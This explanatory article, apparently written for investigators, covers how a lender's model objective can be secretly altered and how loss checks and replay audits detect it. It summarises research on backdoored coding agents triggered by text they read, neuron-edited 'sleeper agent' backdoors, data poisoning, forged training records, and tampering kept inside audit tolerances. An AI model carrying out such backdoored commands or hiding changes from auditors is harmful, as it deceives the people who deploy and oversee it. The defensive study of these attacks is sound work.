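The partnership in the (A)iSpy attack is an example of what Duddu and colleagues call collusion, in which one attacker's work makes another's more effective. In 28 of the 40 papers they surveyed on the subject, one attacker poisons the model during training and another exploits the finished model, for example to find out whose records are in the training data. The second attacker may need only an ordinary customer's access.

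The person who changed the objective and the person who benefits may be different people at different companies, so someone with write access and no apparent motive should stay on the list of suspects until an investigator has looked at whom they deal with. Practice Fusion's developers, for example, had no stake in opioid sales as such, but their employer was selling the sponsorship.

Seven of the 28 papers concern poisoning that makes a model treat demographic groups more differently. Part of Duddu and colleagues' explanation is that poisoning can sharpen the differences in how a model responds to each group. Here they assume that the second stage involves only somebody who measures the difference, not an attacker. A lender's hidden party could exploit that difference without tampering with the model again, by marketing loans to the group that the model now favours.

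The survey also reports five new experiments, only one of which involved poisoning. It tested whether poisoning would help a second attacker who trains a copy of the model from its answers. The survey predicted that it would not, and the copies generally got worse. With the largest number of queries, agreement between the copy and the original fell from 90% to 84% on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 40% on CIFAR-100 at the lowest level of poisoning.

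This is weak evidence about hidden changes because the poisoning did obvious damage. The original model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 62% to 34%, which any owner who measured accuracy would have noticed. The paper also reports the lowest poisoning level inconsistently, as 0.05% in the text and 5% in the table. The damage makes the higher figure more plausible.

Duddu and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic based on correlations, with no guarantee that it predicts collusion correctly. They leave out hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, because they argue that an attacker could not change them usefully without being noticed. That is reasonable for their examples, such as the size of the model and of the training set, but much less so for a class weight, which is also a setting and can be changed by editing one number. None of the experiments described here involved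 tampering with a settings file or a decision threshold, even though these may need the least skill of anything in the table.

### Poisoned data and models from suppliers

Many companies start from a model that somebody else trained, so the supplier belongs on the list of those who could have changed the objective, even without an account on the company's systems. In February 2026, Microsoft distinguished between putting malicious software in such a model's file and training hidden behaviour into its parameters. A malware scan addresses only the malicious software.

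On 12 November 2026, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues published *Trained to betray*, a report on how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. They focus on post-training, when developers adapt a general language model to a particular kind of work.

*Kerkoporta*, which shares three of the report's five named authors, measures an attack of this kind. Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the post-training data and method, publishes the model as a free download and has no control over it afterwards. The victim installs the model voluntarily. When the trigger appears in something the agent reads, such as a search result, the agent issues a harmful command and the surrounding software executes it.

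In tests on two language models, with three coding tools and three harmful actions, the attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. Training on the poisoned examples made the models worse at programming. A further round of training, which rewarded success on ordinary tasks, recovered most or all of the loss and left the backdoor in place. Some of the poisoned models then scored higher on standard tests than the clean originals, so a victim could choose a poisoned model because of its test scores.

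The 96.2% is the best result, not a typical one. In the study, the attack almost never worked unless the model acknowledged the trigger in its written reasoning, so a user who keeps and reads that reasoning has some chance of noticing. The study is about agents that run commands, which a model that only returns a probability of default cannot do. The danger to the lender is indirect, because a poisoned agent working for one of its developers could edit the files that define the objective. None of the three harmful actions in the study was an edit of this kind, but an agent that can run any command its user can run could make one.

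An attacker with write access to a saved model may not need to retrain it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, involves no retraining. Microsoft also found that leading AI agents could detect the edits by looking for anomalous parameters.

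A small model is even easier to edit. The lender's logistic regression has three parameters, and anyone who can open the file can change the one that sets how much missed payments count. The edit would shift the scores of everybody who has missed a payment, but the data, loss code and training log would all be genuine. A detector would find no unusual pattern in three numbers. To discover the edit, the lender would need to check the file against its original checksum, or retrain the model and compare the parameters.

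### What has happened outside the laboratory

The best-known allegation of an insider tampering with training concerns ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 it announced that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It later accused him of writing and altering code to do so. The company said that its commercial products were unaffected and that online reports greatly exaggerated the damage.

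The former intern reportedly denied this and said somebody else was responsible. In November 2024 ByteDance sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. The court accepted the case that month, which does not establish what he did. No later step has been widely reported.

Even if ByteDance's account is right, the case is one of sabotage. The company complained of wasted resources and disrupted work but did not allege that anyone had made a model serve a hidden interest. The accused was an intern, and if an intern could alter the code behind a team's training runs, an investigator who considered only senior engineers and administrators would have missed him.

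Attackers have compromised shared software that AI developers use. In November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building AI agents, contained malicious code that stole credentials as soon as Python started (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*). Some of the stolen credentials were for GitHub Actions and Azure DevOps, services that companies use to build and release software. A thief could use them to change code, so for anyone who installed either release, the accounts on their own list may be compromised.

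*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on AI systems that their owners had left exposed to the internet. The intruders collected credentials, made sure they could return, and used the computers to mine cryptocurrency. This makes money faster than altering a model, which may be one reason there are more reports of it.

In the laboratory studies, researchers gave themselves access to the loss code, the runtime or the saved model, and showed that they could then add a hidden task with little or no loss of accuracy. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen the neuron-editing technique in use. In the real incidents, intruders obtained this kind of access but used it to steal credentials or computing power. None of these incidents involved a changed objective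 weight that made a deployed model's predictions profitable for a hidden party. The closest real case is still Practice Fusion, where people wrote the sponsor's aim into rules by hand.

Such changes may still happen without being reported. Banerjee, who writes on AI policy, points out that the most successful sabotage is the kind nobody hears about, since victims dislike admitting to it and attackers have no reason to publicize it. This is especially true of a tilted model, which keeps working and so gives its owner little reason to investigate.

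## How a changed weight shifts predictions

Each kind of inserted weight shifts a model's scores in a predictable pattern. The formulas for these patterns assume that the model is flexible enough to fit each kind of applicant separately and has enough past loans to learn from. Real models meet these assumptions to varying degrees, and a weight hardly changes the scores of some large networks.

### A weight on one outcome

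Take a large number of applicants who look identical to the lender's model, and suppose that a share p of them will default. The model has to give them all the same score, q. If each defaulter counts w times as much as each repayer, the average loss for these applicants is

−w p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The score that makes this as small as possible is

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 1, the best score is the true probability. With w = 3, applicants with a 5% chance of default get a score of 13.6%, and those with a 20% chance get 42.9%.

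The pattern is simpler in odds, the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. A 20% chance of default means odds of 0.25. A weight of w multiplies everyone's odds by w, so it adds ln w to the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds). For a weight of 3, it adds 1.10. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the matching result for a change in the share of defaulters in the population.

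A hidden party who wants more loans approved would instead put the weight on the repaid loans. A weight of 1.8 on those loans lowers B's score from 60% to 45% and C's from 30% to 19%, which is low enough for C to get a loan.

Every applicant's odds change by the same factor, so their ranking by risk stays the same. The AUC also stays the same, because it measures only how well the model ranks defaulters above repayers. A lender who monitors only the AUC would miss this change, however large the weight.

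Medical data show the same pattern. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regressions on 518 malignant and 2,177 benign cases to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. They balanced the classes by deleting benign cases, copying malignant ones or creating synthetic malignant ones, which should have about the same effect as a weight of 4.2 on the malignant cases. The formula predicts that the log-odds will be too high by 1.44, and on test patients they were too high by 1.32 to 1.50. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. A shift of 1.44 would give a patient whose true risk was 20% a score of 51%.

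XGBoost is a popular library of decision-tree models. Its *Notes on Parameter Tuning* recommends balancing the two classes with a weight if the user cares only about AUC, but warns against rebalancing if the user needs the right probability. A lender that compares scores with a 20% threshold needs the right probability, so a class weight in its training code requires an explanation even if nobody meant any harm.

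### A weight inside one group

Raising the weight of every record in a group by the same factor doesn't change a fully flexible model's predictions, because the weighted share of defaulters in the group stays the same. In a more rigid model, such as the lender's three-parameter regression, it pulls the shared parameters towards the values that fit that group best. To shift one group's scores predictably, a hidden party has to give defaulters and repayers in that group different weights.

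If someone halves the weight of defaulters who had missed payments before, the predicted odds of default halve for applicants with the same history and stay the same for everyone else. Here is the effect on 10,000 invented applicants when the lender refuses anyone with a score above 20%.

| Earlier missed payments | Applicants | True chance of default | Score after the change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
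| No | 5,000 | 5% | 5% | approve |
| No | 3,000 | 10% | 10% | approve |
| No | 1,000 | 40% | 40% | refuse |
| Yes | 400 | 15% | 8.1% | approve |
| Yes | 400 | 30% | 17.6% | refuse → approve |
| Yes | 200 | 60% | 42.9% | refuse |

The lender now approves 400 people it would have refused. If a refusal counts as a prediction of default, the model's accuracy rises from 84.3% to 85.9%, because 70% of those 400 people repay. The lender still loses money on them. If a repaid loan earns one unit and a default costs four, profit falls from 5,350 units to 5,150. With the more common cut-off of 50%, accuracy falls from 87.9% to 87.5%.

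The ranking also changes slightly. Applicants with a 15% chance of default now rank as safer than those with a 10% chance, while the 60% and 40% groups keep their order. In *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, Goto (2026) proved that two scores swap places if the gap between their true log-odds is smaller than the difference between the logarithms of their weights. The proof is for products that a company ranks for each customer, but the algebra is the same for borrowers. Here the difference is ln 2, or 0.69, which is larger than the gap between 15% and 10% (0.46) but smaller than the gap between 60% and 40% (0.81). The overall AUC falls from 0.752 to 0.747, and the AUC within each group does not change.

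The change is clearest among the 1,000 applicants with earlier missed payments. The model predicts 189 defaults in this group, when the true expected number is 300. Statistical tests of a model's outputs can look for a gap of this kind. Across all 10,000 applicants, the model predicts 1,139 defaults against an expected 1,250, which is much easier to dismiss as a slight underestimate.

### A second target

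A second term in the objective moves scores differently from a weight on one outcome. Suppose the company that trains the model also earns a commission when refused applicants take a dearer loan elsewhere. It would like high scores for people who are likely to do that. Let m₁ be the true chance that an applicant defaults and m₂ the chance that the same applicant, if refused, takes the dearer loan. With squared error, where the loss is the square of the difference between the score and the outcome, the model minimises an average loss that depends on q through

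(q − m₁)² + λ(q − m₂)²

The best score is a weighted average of the two targets:

q = (m₁ + λm₂) / (1 + λ)

Log loss gives the same result if both targets are yes-or-no outcomes. With λ = 0.1, an applicant with a 10% chance of default and an 80% chance of taking the more expensive loan gets a score of 16.4%. The lender still approves this applicant, but it refuses anyone with the same 80% chance whose risk of default is above 14%, which is well below the threshold it thinks it is using.

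With λ = 0.1, each score moves one eleventh of the way from the declared target towards the hidden one. Scores stay correct for applicants whose two targets are equal, and move furthest for those whose targets differ most. A weight on one outcome, by contrast, changes everyone's odds by the same factor. If the model's errors grow with some quantity that the lender did not intend it to predict, a second target is a more likely explanation than a leftover class weight. An investigator needs some idea of what the hidden target might be to look for this pattern.

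The collector's late-fee term applies only to borrowers who paid late fees, and it always treats them as having repaid. If f is the share of similar applicants who pay late fees, the best score is

q = m₁ / (1 + λf)

With λ = 2, C's score falls from 30% to 19% if 29% of applicants like C pay late fees. Applicants who never pay them keep their correct scores.

The size of λ is a poor guide to the size of its effect, because the effect depends on the units of the hidden target. Suppose the loss is squared error, the hidden target is the negative of an applicant's late fees in dollars, and applicants like C pay $240 on average. A λ of 0.001 would lower their score from 30% to 6%, even though it looks negligible in a settings file. A reviewer therefore has to compare the contributions of the two terms.

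### Changed costs and thresholds

A hidden party can also leave the scores alone and change what the lender does with them. Write c_FP for the cost of a false positive, here refusing someone who would have repaid, and c_FN for the cost of a false negative, lending to someone who defaults. If correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Elkan derived this from a more general formula that also includes the costs of correct decisions. The lender's costs of 1 and 4 give 20%. Multiplying both costs by ten still gives 20%, because only their ratio matters.

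The number of applicants who change sides depends on how many have scores near the threshold. For the 10,000 applicants in the table, with correct scores:

| Recorded cost of a default | Threshold | Applicants whose decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 20% | none |
| 3 | 25% | none |
| 2 | 33.3% | 400 move from refusal to approval |
| 10 | 9.1% | 3,400 move from approval to refusal |

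The system approves the same 400 people whether somebody halves the recorded cost of a default or halves the weight of defaulters with earlier missed payments. An investigator could not tell the two changes apart here from the decisions alone, because the table contains nobody without missed payments who scores between 20% and 33%. The investigator could tell them apart from the scores, which stay accurate when somebody changes only the costs.

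Elkan also worked out how to swap a threshold for a weight. To make a threshold of t₀ behave like a threshold of t, multiply the weight of the repaid loans by

[t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − t₀) / t₀]

For t₀ = 20% and t = 31%, this gives about 1.8, the weight at which C got a loan. So a reviewer has to read the weight and the threshold together. A lender that gives defaulters a weight of 4 and refuses applicants who score above 50% makes the same decisions as one with no weight and a threshold of 20%. But if somebody kept the weight of 4 and set the threshold to 20%, the lender would refuse everyone with a true chance of default above 5.9%.

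Cost figures can be wrong without any tampering. The German credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loans, assign a cost of 5 to approving a bad customer and 1 to refusing a good one. Elkan points out that these figures mix two baselines, because refusing a customer has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the customer would have repaid. The mistake distorts the total cost but not the threshold, which is one in six either way. A comment in scikit-learn's official example *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, which uses these data, gives the threshold as one in five, which is the ratio of the two costs rather than the result of Elkan's formula.

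The same example also shows that an honestly chosen threshold can be far from the formula's. Choosing the lowest-cost threshold by repeatedly testing on held-out loans gave 2%, while choosing it on the model's own training loans gave 28%. The 28% is unreliable because the model had already fitted those loans. The 2% looks odd, but it reduced the cost on separate test loans to 134 units, from 232 with a 50% threshold. Sheng and Ling, in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (2006), found that a threshold chosen by searching the data beat the formula on nine of twelve datasets. They suggest that a searched threshold also reflects how the data are distributed. A threshold that differs from the formula's is therefore only weak evidence of tampering on its own, but it is a reason to ask how somebody chose it.

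### Trees and saturated scores

Many lenders use boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Goto measured how much of the predicted shift occurs in such a model. The model predicted which of 24 products customers of the bank Santander would add the following month. Each product had its own weight, and buyers were so rare that the weights ranged from 78 to about 8.2 million.

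Goto could measure the shift directly for five products, and the median was 98% of ln w. For the other 19, the weight pushed some scores so close to 1 that the computer stored them as exactly 1.0. Customers with tied scores can't be ranked against each other, and the average AUC per product fell from 0.824 to 0.793. A very large weight can therefore lower the AUC after all. A different estimate, which covered more products, gave a typical shift of 78% of ln w for Santander and 50% for data from Instacart, a grocery delivery company.

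Some settings limit the shift. The XGBoost documentation suggests capping how far each tree can move a score, for instance at 1, when the user needs the right probability. The largest average shift in log-odds is then the number of trees times the learning rate (the fraction of each tree's correction that the model applies) times the cap. With Goto's 60 trees, a rate of 0.05 and a cap of 1, the limit is 3. A weight of 3 needs a shift of 1.10, which is well within the limit, but a weight of 100 needs 4.6 and so cannot take full effect.

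Other tree models respond much less. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, trained random forests and boosted trees on five datasets, including the German credit data. Weights that balanced the two classes raised the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies only from 0.052 to 0.058. Randomly deleting records from the larger class raised it to 0.186. Under the formulas, deletion and weighting should have had similar effects. They probably differed because these trees could fit the training records almost perfectly. If all the loans at the end of a branch defaulted, their predicted chance of default is 100% whatever their weight, but deleting records changes which loans end up together.

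Class weights can also change the shape of the score distribution. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) audited a benchmark for predicting which telephone customers will leave and found that weighted tree models produced scores clustered near 0 and 1. An investigator who looks only for a uniform shift of ln w could miss a weight with this effect.

These departures also make the damage harder to undo. If the weight is known and the model has followed the formula, q / (q + w(1 − q)) recovers the true probability, turning 42.9% back into 20%. Goto found that this correction recovered only 5% of the lost ranking quality on the Santander model, where many scores had reached 1.0. A correction fitted separately for each product to observed outcomes recovered 97%. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) recovered probabilities from a weighted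 pneumonia detector by modelling how the algorithm had learned.

### Large networks that fit every record

The main evidence that a weight's effect can fade during training comes from *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018). Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 1:256 to 256:1. After 1,000 passes over the data, the weight was no longer clearly related to the share of pictures the networks classified as dogs. This held even when 5% of the training labels were wrong, because the networks could memorise the wrong labels too.

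Later work mostly confirms and explains the fading. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a mathematical account. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple case in which a straight line can separate the two classes perfectly. Long training under log loss then leads to the line with the widest margin on either side. Giving a record a whole-number weight is like adding copies of it at the same point, which does not move that line.

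Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a similar result for squared error. Very wide networks that start from the same parameters make nearly the same predictions whether they are trained with or without weights, provided that training reaches zero error and every weight stays above zero. If a record's weight is zero, the network does not have to fit that record, which is consistent with the lasting effect of deletion in the 2018 experiments.

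Several ordinary choices keep the weight's effect alive:

- **Stopping early.** In Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, a network learned two common and two rare handwritten digits. With weights, it was learning all four at a similar pace by step 70. Without them, it began to tell the rare digits apart only around step 183.
- **Penalising large parameters.** This penalty, called L2 regularisation, restored some of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Zhai and colleagues proved that it must be strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.
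- **Using a different loss.** Wang and colleagues showed that weights keep their effect under a loss that falls more slowly than log loss once a record is on the right side of the line.
- **Retraining only the last layer.** Companies often adapt a large network this way, and the last layer usually has too few parameters to fit every record.

In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) worked out how large a weight must be to make two classes' error rates equal when only the last layer is retrained. Suppose one borrower in five defaults and the layer has one input for every five loans. The usual weight would be 4, but their formula gives 7. With two or more inputs for every five loans, no weight would be large enough. Their proof assumes simple bell-shaped data and squared error, though experiments with photographs showed the same trend. An investigator who finds a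 weight in a network's training code therefore also needs to know how long training ran, how strong the penalty was and which layers changed.

Wang and colleagues note that a model with zero loss on every record is still optimal after somebody changes the weights. But no model can reach zero loss on a record with two contradictory targets. Loan B defaulted, for example, but the collector's late-fee term treats it as repaid, with twice the weight. The model then minimizes its loss on Loan B by predicting a one-in-three chance of default, regardless of the network's size or how long it trains.

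## Checking the training code and replaying the run

An investigator who knows which weight changed can work out how the scores should have moved. The most direct way to find that weight is to compare the objective the lender approved with the one its software computed. This can take an afternoon for a small model, but a large one also requires re-running parts of the training, because the code in the repository may not be the code that ran.

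### Freezing the evidence and writing down the objective

The investigator first copies everything that shaped the run, preferably before the team that trained the model hears of the inquiry. This includes the training table, the code with its version history, the settings files, the run log, the exact version of every installed package, any extensions that the runtime loaded, the random seeds and every saved model. Many training methods also keep an optimizer state, a set of running averages that determines the size of the next step. Without it, nobody can resume a run from the middle and get the same result. A checksum of each file, held by someone with no write access to the system, will later show whether anyone altered the copies, but not whether anyone deleted files before the copies were made.

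Next, someone writes down the declared objective as a formula, with every term, every weight and the reason for each. The lender's objective is log loss summed over all loans, with every weight equal to 1 and no other term. The writer should work from the lender's own approvals and should not have seen the training code, because it is easy to assume that an unfamiliar line is there for a reason. The project team's specification may be the wrong source. At Practice Fusion, for example, it already contained the sponsor's edits.

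An extra term can be legitimate. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives the full recipe for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. The recipe includes a second term, z-loss, with a weight of 0.0001, which stops the model's raw scores from growing too large. The paper also plots this term separately, multiplied by its weight, so readers can see how much it contributed. If a lender logs each term this way, an undeclared one is much easier to notice.

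### Comparing the declaration with what ran

The investigator finds the line of code that computes each term in the declaration, then checks that every line affecting the loss corresponds to a declared term. Only the second search will find undeclared additions, and it should cover the code that draws batches as well as the loss function. The investigator should check the settings in force when the run began, which may differ from those in the configuration file if someone typed a value on the command line or a library supplied a default.

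A library can change the objective without anyone intending it. In October 2024, Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) and Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) described such a fault in the training code of Hugging Face's widely used transformers library. Gradient accumulation combines several small batches to imitate one large batch that would not fit in memory. The loss should be the same either way, but the software averaged the mean losses of the small batches. If one batch held 10 words and another held 90, each word in the short batch counted nine times as much as each word in the long one. These objective weights appeared in no settings file, and users discovered the problem by comparing the two losses.

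### Recomputing the loss on a saved batch

The same comparison works for a suspect model. The investigator takes a saved batch and the model's predictions for it, calculates the declared loss in a spreadsheet, and compares the result with the run log. Suppose the batch is the lender's four loans and the log gives a total loss of 5.416. The declared objective gives 2.870, so the logged loss is 2.546 higher.

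A single total does not identify the cause. Running the training code on one loan at a time gives more detail (small differences are due to rounding):

| Loan | Late fees paid | Outcome | Predicted chance of default | Declared loss | Loss from the training code | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | repaid | 10% | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0 |
| B | $90 | defaulted | 60% | 0.511 | 2.343 | 1.833 |
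| C | $240 | repaid | 30% | 0.357 | 1.070 | 0.713 |
| D | $0 | defaulted | 15% | 1.897 | 1.897 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 2.870 | 5.416 | 2.546 |

Only B and C, the two borrowers who paid late fees, have a higher loss than they should. C's loss is exactly three times what it should be, which looks like a sample weight of 3. B's loss is 4.59 times what it should be, so if these are sample weights, the two loans are weighted differently.

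The investigator can test this by changing B's predicted chance of default from 60% to 80%. B did default, so the declared loss falls to 0.223, and a sample weight of 4.59 would make it 1.024. The training code returns 3.442, so B's loss rises although the prediction has improved. The excess over the declared loss is 3.219, which is twice the loss B would have if B had repaid. The same is true of the excess of 1.833 at 60%. The code therefore contains a second term, the collector's, which treats late-fee payers as having repaid and has an objective weight of 2. An investigator who looked only at C would have mistaken this term for a sample weight of 3.

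Other batches can confirm the finding. Dividing each batch's excess by the suspected term should give 2 every time. If the guess about the hidden target is wrong, the result will vary from batch to batch.

A gap in either direction matters. Training code often logs a weighted average, dividing by the sum of the weights. If someone tripled the weight of loan C in such code, the logged loss would fall from 0.717 to 0.597, because C's loss is below the average. Some gaps are innocent. For example, some training code randomly switches off parts of the network, so the investigator has to use the same random seed or turn this feature off.

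This test fails if the code logs the declared loss while training on a different one. It also misses a weight hidden in how often the software samples each record, and tampering in the runtime below the training code. To find these, the investigator has to examine how training changed the parameters.

### Replay, step by step

The simplest way to check the lender's regression is to train it again. Log loss on a formula like this normally has one lowest point, so minimizing it again on the same records gives the same three parameters to many decimal places. A large network may take weeks to train, so an auditor can usually re-run only part of the recorded training run and check that it gives the recorded result, which is called replay.

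*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) defined the log needed to replay a training run. The trainer saves the model's state at various points, a list of the training records used between each point and the next, signatures of those records, and details such as the optimizer and the loss.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, built an audit on this idea for a model owner who pays an outside provider to train a model. It runs as follows:

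1. The owner publishes the task: the starting model, the data, the loss function, the optimizer, the random seeds, the order of the records and the tolerance for the final comparison.
2. The provider trains the model and saves its state at the end of every interval, for example every 2,000 steps.
3. The provider combines the checksums of all the saved states into one and posts it on a blockchain, where nobody can alter it. This is a commitment.
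4. A random number that did not exist before the commitment selects some of the intervals.
5. The provider hands over the saved states at the start and end of each selected interval, and the auditors check them against the commitment.
6. Each auditor re-runs the interval from its recorded start, with the same records in the same order, and compares the result with the recorded end.

The provider has to commit to its records before the auditors choose which intervals to replay. Otherwise it could tamper with some intervals and then produce clean records for the chosen ones. Each interval starts from the state where the previous one ended, the first state has to match the declared starting model, and the last has to match the model the owner receives. The provider therefore cannot show the auditors an honest run and deliver a different model.

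An investigator who arrives after the event rarely has a commitment to work from. The saved models may be genuine, but the hidden party could have replaced them.

### Why honest runs differ

An honest replay on a different computer usually gives slightly different parameters, because computers round almost every result and the order of operations affects the rounding. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in which a computer adds 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.1628, then rounds the sum to 16 bits. The answer is 23.375 or 23.391, depending on the order of addition.

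GPUs, the chips that do most training, split a long sum among thousands of parallel workers. Different GPU models split it differently, which can slightly change the result, and these small differences build up over many steps. Many frameworks have a "deterministic mode", but Donaghy and colleagues point out that it guarantees the same result only on the same machine. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), even the same hardware can give different results if it schedules the work differently.

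*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes each recorded state as the sum of the previous state, the update that training should have made, and a small, bounded error. The auditor has to decide how large an error to accept, and a hidden party can make any change within that limit.

Forged records have been a serious weakness of Proof-of-Learning. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that someone could forge records that passed verification, and concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better theory of how networks train. Chang and colleagues wrote two years later that the weakness remained. They were concerned with thieves who invent a training history for a stolen model, but a provider could invent a clean history for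 a tampered model the same way.

### Setting the tolerance

Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of parameters. A gradient lists how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The auditors calculate it twice on the same batch, at the end state the provider recorded and at the one they reached themselves. They sort the differences by size, both absolute and relative to the gradient, and check them at 23 percentiles. The provider passes only if every figure is within its limit. A single distance between two sets of parameters can miss a large change to a few of them, and training methods that cap or shrink each step can make tampering look smaller than it was.

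To set the limits, someone trains honestly for a short time, replays that stretch on different GPUs, and records the largest differences. Su and colleagues used nine NVIDIA GPU models and one AMD model, then tripled the limits for safety. Even without tripling, the limits wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps, or 13 out of 3,000. With tripling, limits set on one dataset wrongly rejected 1.1% of intervals on another.

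These rates apply to single intervals, and one rejection is enough to fail the provider. At a rate of 1.1%, an audit of 25 intervals would fail an honest provider about 24% of the time if the errors were independent. A lender should therefore set the limits using its own data.

Su and colleagues tested four forms of cheating on language, image and image-generation models: skipping part of each batch, reusing old gradients, calculating with less precision than promised and altering the input. The audit detected every case in the intervals it examined. Skipping one-tenth of a batch most resembles changing sample weights, because it gives the skipped records a weight of zero.

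In a harder test, the provider knew the limits and tried to stay within them. At each step it added λ times the gradient of a hidden target to the normal gradient, which is equivalent to adding a second term with weight λ to the loss. The provider wanted to change the model's answers on chosen examples that the model had originally got right by a narrow margin. Without an audit, this worked on 86% of the examples for the language model Qwen3-4B and on all of them for the image classifier ResNet-152 and the text classifier BERT-large. It never worked when the provider had to stay within the limits. The largest λ that passed for Qwen3-4B was around one millionth.

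Ordinary performance figures would not have exposed the manipulation. In a separate experiment with no audit, Su and colleagues trained ResNet for 10,000 steps and tampered with 100 steps for each of ten targets. All ten manipulations worked, while the model's accuracy at classifying pictures fell from 93.14% to 93.06%, a net loss of eight correct answers on the standard test set of 10,000 pictures. All ten also worked on Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy on individual words and word fragments rose by 0.024 percentage points.

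The researchers compared their method with a version of Proof-of-Learning that measures one overall distance between the parameters. The table shows how often the manipulation worked when the provider stayed within that distance.

| Model | 1 step per interval | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

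With the gradient limits, the figure was 0% in every cell. Su and colleagues built their own version of Proof-of-Learning rather than reproducing the full original system, so the comparison is stronger evidence for their choice of measure than against all parameter-based audits. Long intervals between saved states require far less storage. In their example, saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut the provider's storage from 90.6 terabytes to 46.5 gigabytes.

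The audit added 14.3% to the computing time for training. That figure is for a million steps in intervals of 2,000, with five auditors who each re-run 5% of the intervals, and it excludes the time spent setting the limits. It looks low because the auditors together repeat a quarter of the work. A re-run step must therefore have taken little more than half as long as an original one. A lender planning such an audit would be safer to allow for 25% more computing time.

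The result depends on several assumptions. Most of the auditors must be honest, and so must whoever sets the limits, so the company that trains the model cannot set them. The provider must keep the evidence and hand it over. The auditors also see the training data, which is a problem when the data are people's loan records. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer state, and their method does not detect changes too small to show in the gradients. They also warn that the limits may no longer hold after a substantial change to the model, the training method or the hardware.

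### How many intervals to audit

An audit can find tampering only in the intervals it opens. If t of K intervals contain tampering and the auditors open q at random, the chance that they open at least one of the t is

1 − C(K − t, q) / C(K, q)

where C(n, q) is the number of ways to choose q things from n. For a run of 100 intervals, assuming that a replay always exposes tampering in an interval it covers:

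| Intervals with tampering | Audit 5 | Audit 20 | Audit 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 23% | 68% | 95% |
| 20 | 68% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An undeclared term that stays in the loss from the first step to the last affects every interval, so replaying any one of them is enough to detect it. A hidden party who expects an audit would tamper as briefly as possible. The ResNet experiment shows that tampering with 100 steps in 10,000 can change one answer. Su and colleagues did not test how long it would take to shift the scores of a whole group.

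Because an audit is unlikely to catch brief tampering, the researchers propose that the provider pay a deposit, which it loses if any audited interval fails. In their example, auditing 5% of the intervals requires a deposit of about $493. But the deposit has to grow with what the provider could gain by cheating. Suppose an undetected change is worth $1 million to the fee collector and the audit has a 5% chance of finding it. With their assumed false alarm rate of 0.5%, the researchers' formula gives a deposit of about $21 million, before small adjustments for the provider's fee and costs. Few providers would agree to that, so a lender with this much at stake would do better to audit more intervals.

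### Exact replay

If the replay matches the original bit for bit, nobody has to set a tolerance. To make this possible, Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer calculate at high precision, round the results, and record the rounding direction whenever a number was close to a rounding boundary. An auditor with a different GPU then rounds those numbers the same way. If the results still differ, the trainer and auditor compare checksums at the halfway point of the run, then halfway through the part that contains the first difference, and so on. This search finds the first differing state among a million saved states in about 20 comparisons. The method worked across three NVIDIA GPUs for models of up to 117 million parameters. Su and colleagues estimate that it would need more than a thousand times as much storage as their own method.

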